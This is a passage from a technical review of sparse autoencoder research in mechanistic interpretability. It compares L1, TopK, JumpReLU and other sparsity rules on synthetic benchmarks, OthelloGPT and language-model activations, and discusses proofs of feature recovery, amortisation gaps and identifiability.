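Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, set out to map when L1 autoencoders recover features and when they merge them. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, with up to eight active on average. In some settings, features came in pairs in which one never occurred without the other, and theory predicts that autoencoders will merge such pairs.

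In 200 training runs across ten settings, no autoencoder recovered all the features, and none had a latent that met the study's definition of a merged pair. Reconstruction was almost perfect, but only 0.42% of the possible matches between features and latents reached a cosine of 0.95. The median feature's best match had a cosine between about 0.5 and 0.7. Training for twice as long made no difference in the one setting where Plascencia tried it. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training procedure also produced no full recovery and no merging, though a third of them had too few latents to recover every feature.

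This null result is weaker evidence about trade-off curves than it may seem. The learned codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones, which means at least 75 active latents on average for a vector of 64 numbers. With that many active latents, an autoencoder can reconstruct well from almost any well-spread set of directions. A trade-off curve would show these autoencoders at very high L0, where nobody would take low error as a sign of success.

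The study is more informative about L1. Its largest λ was 0.01, which in the simple one-latent case subtracts only 0.01 from strengths between 1 and 2. Alignment with the true features was best at λ = 0.003 and worse at 0.01, which suggests that the weak penalty doesn't explain the dense codes. Conjecture had recovered nearly all features with L1 in an easier case, with five features active at a time and two per dimension instead of four. Plascencia didn't test TopK or JumpReLU, so nobody knows whether they would have done better on the harder data.

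### A larger benchmark with known features

*SynthSAEBench* comes closer to a language model in scale. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features are correlated, some occur only with a more general feature, and they range from common to very rare. The autoencoders have only 4,096 latents because researchers assume that real dictionaries also have fewer latents than there are features.

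BatchTopK and JumpReLU detected the features almost equally well and had nearly the same reconstruction error. But Matryoshka autoencoders matched the features best despite their poor reconstruction.

Reconstruction error and feature recovery disagreed most clearly for matching pursuit, a method that chooses latents one at a time. It picks the direction that best fits the activation vector, subtracts that part, and repeats the search on what is left. It had the lowest error of any method tested but recovered the true features poorly. When the researchers squeezed the same features into fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved while its learned features got worse. They think it reduces the error by using accidental overlaps between features. A more thorough search for a sparse code can therefore improve the trade-off curve without improving the dictionary.

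L1 also did better than its usual curves would suggest. When the researchers varied each feature's strength more widely, of all the methods L1 produced the dictionaries with the highest average cosine similarity to the true features. Every method got worse at detecting when features were present, because weak activations were hard to distinguish from interference. The best rule may therefore depend on whether a researcher needs accurate directions or accurate codes.

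Among the sparse autoencoders, Matryoshka autoencoders detected the features best, with an F1 score of about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained on the correct labels averaged 0.97. The features were directions in superposition, so the shortfall can't come from superposition theory being false.

### Known board states in OthelloGPT

OthelloGPT, a small language model that learned to predict legal moves in Othello, offers a test case that falls between artificial features and language. For most squares, linear classifiers can determine from the model's activation vectors whether the square is empty, holds the player's own piece or holds the opponent's. One researcher trained autoencoders on the model with several sparsity methods and counted the latents that worked as good classifiers for one state of one square. A latent counted as good if it ranked a random positive example above a random negative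 one at least 90% of the time.

| Method | Good classifiers | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky top-k, which lets small values through below the top k | 45 | 13.2% |
| Top-k with a number of latents that adapts to the input | 43 | 18.5% |
| Smoothed L0 penalty | 38 | 7.9% |
| Ordinary TopK | 34 | 13.2% |
| L1 penalty | 29 | not reported |
| Penalty on everything outside the top k | 28 | 12.3% |
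| Penalty on a ratio that equals k for k equal values | 21 | 7.7% |

The method with the lowest reported error found the fewest classifiers, and the one with the highest error found nearly the most. But these autoencoders differed widely in sparsity. The adaptive method kept about 4% of latents active and the ratio penalty kept about 26%, so the results in the table come from different parts of the methods' trade-off curves.

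The researcher regarded the experiments as a search for promising methods, not as strong evidence against L1. He or she chose the settings by guesswork, used an arbitrary 90% cutoff, and ran only a small search for most methods. An earlier L1 autoencoder on the same network had found 33 good classifiers, so ordinary TopK's 34 is hardly an improvement. The network may also represent lines of pieces instead of single squares, in which case a latent could match a real feature and still count as a failure.

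### What benchmarks on language models can measure

SAEBench is the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders on language models. It uses proxies for how well an autoencoder recovers the true features, such as accuracy in sparse probing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked several of these proxies on 35 autoencoders trained on data from *SynthSAEBench*, where the true features are known.

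Sparse probing scores tracked the match with the true features reasonably well. For features that the dictionary could represent, rank correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.87, depending on the task and the number of latents used. But on the easiest task, nearly all autoencoders scored above 99%, even though their average cosine similarity with the features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. On another test, which measures how well switching off latents removes an unwanted association, a perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

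On Gemma 2 2B, no test of latent quality separated autoencoders as cleanly as squared error did. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka autoencoders from three random starting points each, and on many of the tests a different autoencoder won from each starting point. This helps explain why researchers rely on trade-off curves, since squared error ranks autoencoders precisely while the alternatives mostly give noise. But a precise ranking by error can still be wrong about which autoencoder has truer features.

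Mencattini and colleagues used their theorem to judge the same benchmarks. When one autoencoder in a pair had both a lower L0 and a lower error, they expected it to score worse on any true measure of mixing. On scores based on automatic explanations, however, it did better in 89% of pairs for TopK on Gemma and in 99% for L1. They concluded that these scores are unreliable.

The same numbers could also be evidence that a better curve means truer features, because the autoencoders with better reconstruction at lower L0 also had latents that were easier to explain. The theorem doesn't rule this out. It limits the best possible autoencoder at each L0 and error, but a trained autoencoder can fall short of that limit on all three measures, and better training can then improve all three. The explainability scores may also favour a low L0 for reasons unrelated to true features.

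### A test that could decide it

The artificial experiments show that an autoencoder can lower its error by learning the wrong directions, but they differ on where on the curve this happens. *Sparse but Wrong* found the greatest damage at low L0 and Bal found it at high L0, but the true number of active features was 11 in the first and below 2 in the second. Low error and correct features seem more likely to go together near the true number, which a researcher working on a language model doesn't know.

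A test on a real network would need variables that researchers can establish without a sparse autoencoder, such as the board state in OthelloGPT, or concepts that a linear classifier detects and whose directions change the model's output when altered. Researchers would train autoencoders with each of the four rules, using the same dictionary sizes, L0s from about 10 to several hundred, and several random starting points. For each known variable, they would record whether a latent has the right direction, activates when the variable is present, and has the expected effect when switched off. They would then check whether, at each L0, the rule with the lower error also recovers more of the variables.

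Finding enough variables is the hard part. Bal tried a version of this on one autoencoder for GPT-2 Small, with 83 concepts and a much looser cosine cutoff of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of those seven latents never activated for its concept. The largest classifier test in SAEBench has 113 datasets, and Chanin found it the most reliable of the tests, but it measures detection, not whether the model uses the direction. Researchers could keep using the curves to choose a rule if the rankings by error and by recovery agreed over a wide range of L0s, but if the rankings agreed only near one value, researchers would have to find that value before they could learn anything about features from the curves.

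## What proofs of feature recovery require of the penalty, the encoder and the training

Proofs of feature recovery start from known features, which studies of language models don't have. They assume that activation vectors combine the feature directions as superposition theory describes, and are used to determine whether a given procedure would find those directions. Most of these proofs depend on what the encoder can compute and which dictionary training arrives at. One would expect them to depend on a sparsity rule instead if superposition theory dictated one.

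### What a single encoder step can compute

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that the usual encoder cannot recover all sparse codes, even when recovery is possible. Suppose a matrix stores n features in m dimensions, and at most K features are active on any input, with K at least 2. If m is smaller than n but large enough for compressed sensing to work, an encoder that multiplies by one matrix and then applies a fixed non-linear function must get some of the codes wrong. The amortisation gap is how much worse this encoder does than solving for each input's code separately.

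The encoder E receives only h = Wx, so its pre-activations are EWx. Let G be the n × n matrix EW. If feature i is present alone with strength 1, latent i must equal 1, so Gᵢᵢ = 1. If feature j is then added, also with strength 1, the value of latent i becomes Gᵢᵢ + Gᵢⱼ but should still be 1, so Gᵢⱼ = 0. Repeating this for every pair makes G the identity matrix, which has rank n. But G has rank at most m, because h has only m dimensions, so no such encoder exists.

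O'Neill and colleagues wrote the proof for a ReLU without biases. The central step also holds for JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK, because under all of them an active latent outputs its pre-activation unchanged. A bias doesn't help, since it adds the same amount whether or not feature j is present. The argument doesn't involve the penalty, so replacing L1 with L0 would not close the gap.

The theorem's standard is exact recovery of every possible code, so an encoder fails if it outputs 1.02 where the true value is 1. But earlier proofs, which O'Neill and colleagues discuss, show that a one-step encoder can find the right active latents with high probability if the weights start close to the true dictionary and the codes are random.

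Experiments are therefore needed to show how much the gap matters. O'Neill and colleagues trained encoders directly on the true codes for 16 features in eight dimensions, with three features active at a time. An encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units had a correlation with the true codes about 0.1 higher than the one-step encoder's. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

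### A solver with the true dictionary

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders with FISTA, a solver that minimises the L1 objective separately for each input. FISTA is a faster version of the proximal gradient method and usually takes at least 100 steps. The artificial features had random directions and strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. The researchers scored each method by matching latents to features and averaging the correlations between their values, so perfect recovery scores 1.

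When FISTA was given the true dictionary, its score rose sharply to nearly 1 once the number of dimensions passed about 2k ln(n/k), where n is the number of features and k is the number active. For 100 features with ten active, that is 47 dimensions. Compressed sensing predicts this sudden transition. The autoencoders also improved with more dimensions, but levelled off at scores between 0.2 and 0.5.

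The penalty can't explain this difference, because FISTA and the ReLU autoencoder both used L1. The comparison doesn't isolate the amortisation gap either, because FISTA started with the true dictionary while the autoencoders had to learn theirs.

### A solver with a learned dictionary

To separate errors in the encoder from errors in the dictionary, Barin-Pacela and colleagues froze the dictionaries of trained autoencoders and replaced the encoders with FISTA, an iterative solver. This made little difference for most autoencoders, which scored about 0.15 to 0.4 with either method. A classical method that alternates between running FISTA and updating the dictionary scored about 0.75 to 0.95 on the smaller problems. The autoencoders' dictionary vectors had the right lengths but pointed in the wrong directions, which a better solver cannot correct.

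TopK was an exception when there were only 100 features. Its directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA scored about 0.87 using these directions, even on combinations of features that had not occurred in training. But only about half of the latents the TopK encoder activated were correct, so the encoder was the weak part here, as one would expect from the theorem. The paper is inconsistent about larger problems. According to the text, TopK's advantage disappears by 5,000 features, but according to a figure caption, the cosine is above 0.9 at every size.

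With 10,000 features, the classical method's score also fell to about 0.3, but FISTA with the true dictionary still scored at least 0.95. At that scale, finding the dictionary is therefore harder than inferring the codes once the dictionary is known.

The low scores of the ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders may partly reflect their settings. The weight λ on their sparsity penalty was only 0.0001, and in some experiments they activated about 90% of their latents, so their codes were hardly sparse. Conjecture's L1 autoencoders had recovered nearly all the features in similar data, so a search over λ might have raised their scores.

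The alternating method also works on real activations, though the benefit is small. On Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents, simple classifiers trained on its codes averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for TopK codes and 95.6% for the raw activation vectors.

### Whether the network can read what a solver finds

Bricken and colleagues kept the encoder weak because a stronger method might find features that the network itself cannot access. Each neuron in the next layer of a language model processes an activation vector much as an encoder does, by taking a weighted sum, adding a bias and applying a non-linear function. If identifying a feature takes a hundred rounds of search, a single neuron probably can't identify it, and the feature may play no part in the network's computation.

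The difference between what is stored and what one step can read could be large. Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider a million features with 100 active at a time. Up to constant factors, a non-linear solver needs about 920 dimensions to recover them, and a linear readout needs about 20,000. By the same formulas, 4,096 dimensions, a typical width for a language model, would be enough for about 540 active features with a solver but only about 38 with a linear readout. A neuron or an encoder can do somewhat better than a linear readout because a threshold removes small false readings.

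O'Neill and colleagues think restricting the encoder to a weak one is excessive, since activation vectors come from many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation. They trained three kinds of encoder on GPT-2 Small, all with an L1 penalty and 16,896 latents. One took a single step, one had a hidden layer, and one solved for each input's latents in 100 steps. In an automatic interpretability test on 500 latents of each kind, the median score was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for the other two.

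This is good evidence that a stronger encoder doesn't necessarily produce latents that are harder for people to understand. It doesn't answer Bricken and colleagues' objection, which was about which features the network itself can use. Testing that would require changing a feature that only the stronger encoder finds and checking whether later layers respond as expected. The network may also have many layers after the one under study, so it could extract a feature in several steps even if no single neuron can.

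If Bricken and colleagues are right, the theory dictates that the encoder should compute no more than the network's next step can, whereas O'Neill and colleagues' position implies that it should compute more. Neither position determines which penalty to use, because researchers can train a one-step encoder with any of the four rules, and a solver can minimise L1 or search for the fewest latents. The argument for a weak encoder does count slightly against TopK, because TopK decides whether a latent is active by comparing it with all the others, which a single neuron in the next layer cannot do.

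### Encoders that take several steps

Some encoders, such as matching pursuit, fall between a single step and a full search. Matching pursuit fits one latent at a time to what is still unexplained, so it takes account of overlap, but it never revises a value once it is set. If two features are present with strengths 1.0 and 0.8, and their directions have a cosine of 0.5, the first latent also picks up part of the second feature and gets a value of 1.4, which leaves only 0.6 for the second latent. FISTA adjusts both values together and arrives at the right ones, apart from the shrinkage that L1 causes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also point out that matching pursuit can't remove a wrongly chosen latent.

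A recurrent encoder feeds its own code back in. Nelson and colleagues compute

z⁽ⁱ⁾ = AbsTopK(Sz⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + E(h − b))

starting from z = 0 and repeating the step five times. The learned matrix S lets each latent take account of the others that are already active. On artificial data, this made training almost perfectly reproducible. Two training runs activated nearly the same latents, with an overlap of 0.997 between their active sets, compared with 0.487 for a one-step encoder. (The overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.)

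On activations from Pythia-160M, by contrast, the recurrent encoder lowered the error from 0.179 to 0.148, but the overlap between runs fell from 0.526 to 0.375. On the vision model DINOv2, the overlap fell from 0.585 to 0.356. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training rather than to a limit on what the encoder can compute. Another possibility is that real activations don't have a single sparse decomposition for a better encoder to find.

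### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong directions

Even an encoder that can represent the right solution may not learn it. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved that an autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs perfectly without learning any of the true features. They analyse the case where features are so rare that nearly every input contains at most one. The error is then zero if and only if the autoencoder rebuilds each feature's direction correctly when that feature is alone:

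Wᵢ = Dσ(EWᵢ) for every feature i

If there are more latents than features, these equations have many solutions. For example, an autoencoder can reconstruct two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) with zero error from four latents along the diagonals, (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and their opposites. It reconstructs each feature from a pair of latents with a value of 0.71 each, but no latent has a cosine above 0.71 with either feature.

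A sparsity rule could exclude this solution. For an input with one feature, the diagonal dictionary gives an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 1.41, while the true dictionary gives 1 for both. L0 and L1 penalties would therefore both favour the true directions if the features rarely occur together. TopK would exclude the diagonal solution with k = 1 but not with k = 2. Tang and colleagues analyse a loss with no sparsity penalty, so their result shows that reconstruction alone is not enough to recover the features, but not that every penalised loss has the same problem.

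Training can also get stuck before the error reaches zero. Suppose one latent responds to both features and the other is dead. The live latent reconstructs each feature as (0.5, 0.5), and a small change to only the encoder or only the decoder brings no improvement. Tang and colleagues prove that such sticking points exist for any grouping of features into latents that an encoder can produce, as long as some latent responds to several features. The proof only requires that each latent output either zero or its pre-activation, so it covers all four rules. This helps explain why resampling dead latents works.

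The same paper includes a benchmark in which autoencoders with 16,000 latents were trained on 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions, each present in 1% of inputs. A feature counted as recovered if its similarity to some latent's encoder direction was above 0.95. In a second set of runs, the researchers pulled some latents towards known features, which they call feature anchoring, and measured recovery only for the remaining features.

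| Rule | Features recovered | Average best match | Features recovered with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0% | 0.205 | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0.237 | 0% |
| TopK | 84.9% | 0.983 | 87.6% |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 0.981 | 89.4% |

This result favors rules that fix the number of active latents, but it may not be decisive. If the encoder directions had length 1, 16,000 random directions would have an average best match of about 0.15, so the ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders had learned almost nothing. JumpReLU did about as well as BatchTopK in the harder *SynthSAEBench*, so the failure here seems more likely to come from poor settings than from the rule itself.

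The theorem doesn't explain the table either. It approximates the true loss one feature at a time, with an error of at most n²(1 − S)² times the largest possible reconstruction error, where n is the number of features and S is the probability that a feature is absent. This bound is informative only if inputs contain fewer than one active feature on average, but inputs in the benchmark average ten.

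### Several codes for one input

Nelson and colleagues study a different problem, identifiability. They call an autoencoder identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and signs of the latents. They prove that fixing the dictionary doesn't always make a TopK autoencoder identifiable, because for some dictionaries every accurate encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs.

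A dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) illustrates this. The activation vector (2, 1) equals twice the first direction plus the second, and also the first direction plus 1.41 times the third. Both codes use two latents and have no error, so with k = 2 the TopK loss is the same for both. An L1 penalty would favour the second code, whether or not the network had used it.

The repair has three parts: signed latents, a recurrent encoder and a new term in the loss. The new term acts on the dictionary. It takes the 2k latents with the largest pre-activations, in absolute value, and penalises overlap among their directions. For directions of length 1, the term equals

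(1/2k) Σᵢ≠ⱼ (dᵢ·dⱼ)²

where the sum runs over pairs of those latents. This pushes directions that might be active together towards right angles. The classical recovery condition requires something similar of every possible combination, which nobody can check for a large dictionary. Nelson and colleagues require it only of combinations that arise from pairs of observed inputs.

They then prove that two autoencoders have nearly the same dictionaries and codes if both reconstruct accurately, both satisfy this weaker condition, and the data contain latents in enough different combinations and strengths. For example, two latents must not always occur together. The differences between the two autoencoders go to zero as the reconstruction error does.

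The theorem guarantees that two runs will agree, but not that they will recover the true features. Both could learn the same mixed latents, as might happen when k is too low for the data. The theorem also assumes codes with at most k active latents and doesn't compare them with codes trained under L1 or L0 penalties.

In practice, the new term had mixed results. On Pythia-160M, TopK's active sets overlapped by 0.398 between runs. Signed latents raised the overlap to 0.631, but adding the new term lowered it to 0.526. On DINOv2, signed latents raised the overlap from 0.519 to 0.524, and adding the new term raised it to 0.585.

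### When only one feature is active

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out the best possible solution for a simple autoencoder. It has no biases and no sparsity penalty, and its decoder is the transpose of its encoder. If the feature directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in the toy model, then Wᵀ is an optimal encoder. The code is therefore

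z = σ(WᵀWx)

This autoencoder has the correct dictionary but still produces many wrong codes. Suppose two features have opposite directions and strengths of 1.0 and 0.8, and a third feature, at right angles to them, has a strength of 0.5. The code is (0.2, 0, 0.5), so the strongest feature gets a smaller value than the weakest. With three features at 120 degrees to each other and strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the code is (0.3, 0, 0), so two active features are missing from it.

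These errors look like L1 shrinkage but occur without an L1 penalty. The features cancel one another before the encoder receives the activation vector, so a better encoder wouldn't help in these examples.

The problem goes away as S approaches 1, because nearly every non-empty input then contains a single feature, with no others to cancel it. Cui and colleagues prove that, in this limit, the optimal autoencoder recovers the features exactly if no two feature directions have a positive cosine. If the autoencoder also has exactly as many latents as there are features, this solution is unique apart from the order of the latents.

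The theorem requires features to be much sparser than researchers assume they are in language models. With 1,000 features, each active on 0.01% of inputs, an average input contains 0.1 features, and even then about 5% of non-empty inputs contain more than one. Researchers usually train autoencoders to use tens or hundreds of latents per token. The theorem explains why recovery can succeed when features are extremely sparse, but it has little bearing on the usual case.

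Cui and colleagues propose a remedy that changes the reconstruction error instead of the sparsity rule. It gives less weight to dimensions where many features seem to overlap, using variance as a rough indicator of overlap. With TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M, this raised an automatic interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

### A rule with its own guarantee

The best example of a sparsity rule with a proof of recovery is bias adaptation, which is not one of the four. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. Bias adaptation controls how often each latent is active over many inputs, rather than how many latents are active on one input. The encoder and decoder share their directions, and the loss contains only the reconstruction error. Gradient descent trains everything except the encoder biases.

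A separate procedure sets those biases. It records how often each latent is active over a large set of inputs, together with the latent's largest pre-activation, r. Every 50 training steps or so, it makes two kinds of correction:

- If a latent is active more often than a target frequency p, its bias falls by γ₋r, where γ₋ is a small constant.
- If a latent is active on fewer than one input in a million, its bias rises by γ₊ times the average r of the latents in its group, where γ₊ is another small constant.

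Suppose a latent's target activation frequency is 1%, but it is active on 3% of inputs, with a largest pre-activation of 0.5. If γ₋ is 0.1, the bias falls by 0.05, so the latent responds to fewer inputs. Biases stay between −1 and 0, so a latent can exceed its target if it represents a very common feature.

This rule is the closest of those discussed so far to the toy model's definition of sparsity, because it makes each latent inactive with roughly a chosen probability. It also lets latents for rare features have higher thresholds, which a single λ does not encourage.

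Chen and colleagues assume in their proof that every activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions with non-negative weights. There may be more features than dimensions, but the number of features can grow at most polynomially with the number of dimensions. The researchers also have to define recovery, because the same data can be decomposed in several ways by reordering the features, rescaling them or splitting one into several. They therefore require only the correct directions and accept a split feature as a refinement.

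Under further conditions, bias adaptation with one target frequency provably finds all the feature directions. The autoencoder has to be wide enough that some latents start well placed, and the proof then follows the weights through training until they converge. The target frequency also has to suit the data, because a latent mainly learns features whose frequency is close to its target. This result doesn't conflict with the amortisation-gap theorem, because an autoencoder can find the right directions and still get some codes wrong.

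Real features probably differ widely in frequency, so Chen and colleagues also built a version that divides the latents into ten groups, with targets from 10% down to 0.1%. They tested it on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, using about 66,000 latents and 100 million tokens.

At equal sparsity, the grouped method reconstructed activation vectors about as well as TopK and better than L1. Its latents were more consistent across three random starting points than TopK's. L1's latents were more consistent than the grouped method's in three of four comparisons, and the grouped method did better only among the 0.05% of latents with the strongest activations. The test used fairly dense codes, since TopK needed a k of about 300 to match the grouped method's error.

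The grouped method needs less tuning than the alternatives. Its results changed little with the number of groups or the lowest target, as long as there were at least ten groups and the highest target was between 10% and 50%. But the guarantee covers only the version with a single target, which did worse than the grouped one in every experiment. The proof shows that bias adaptation is sufficient on data of this kind, but it doesn't show that bias adaptation is necessary, because it doesn't establish that L1, TopK or JumpReLU would fail on the same data.
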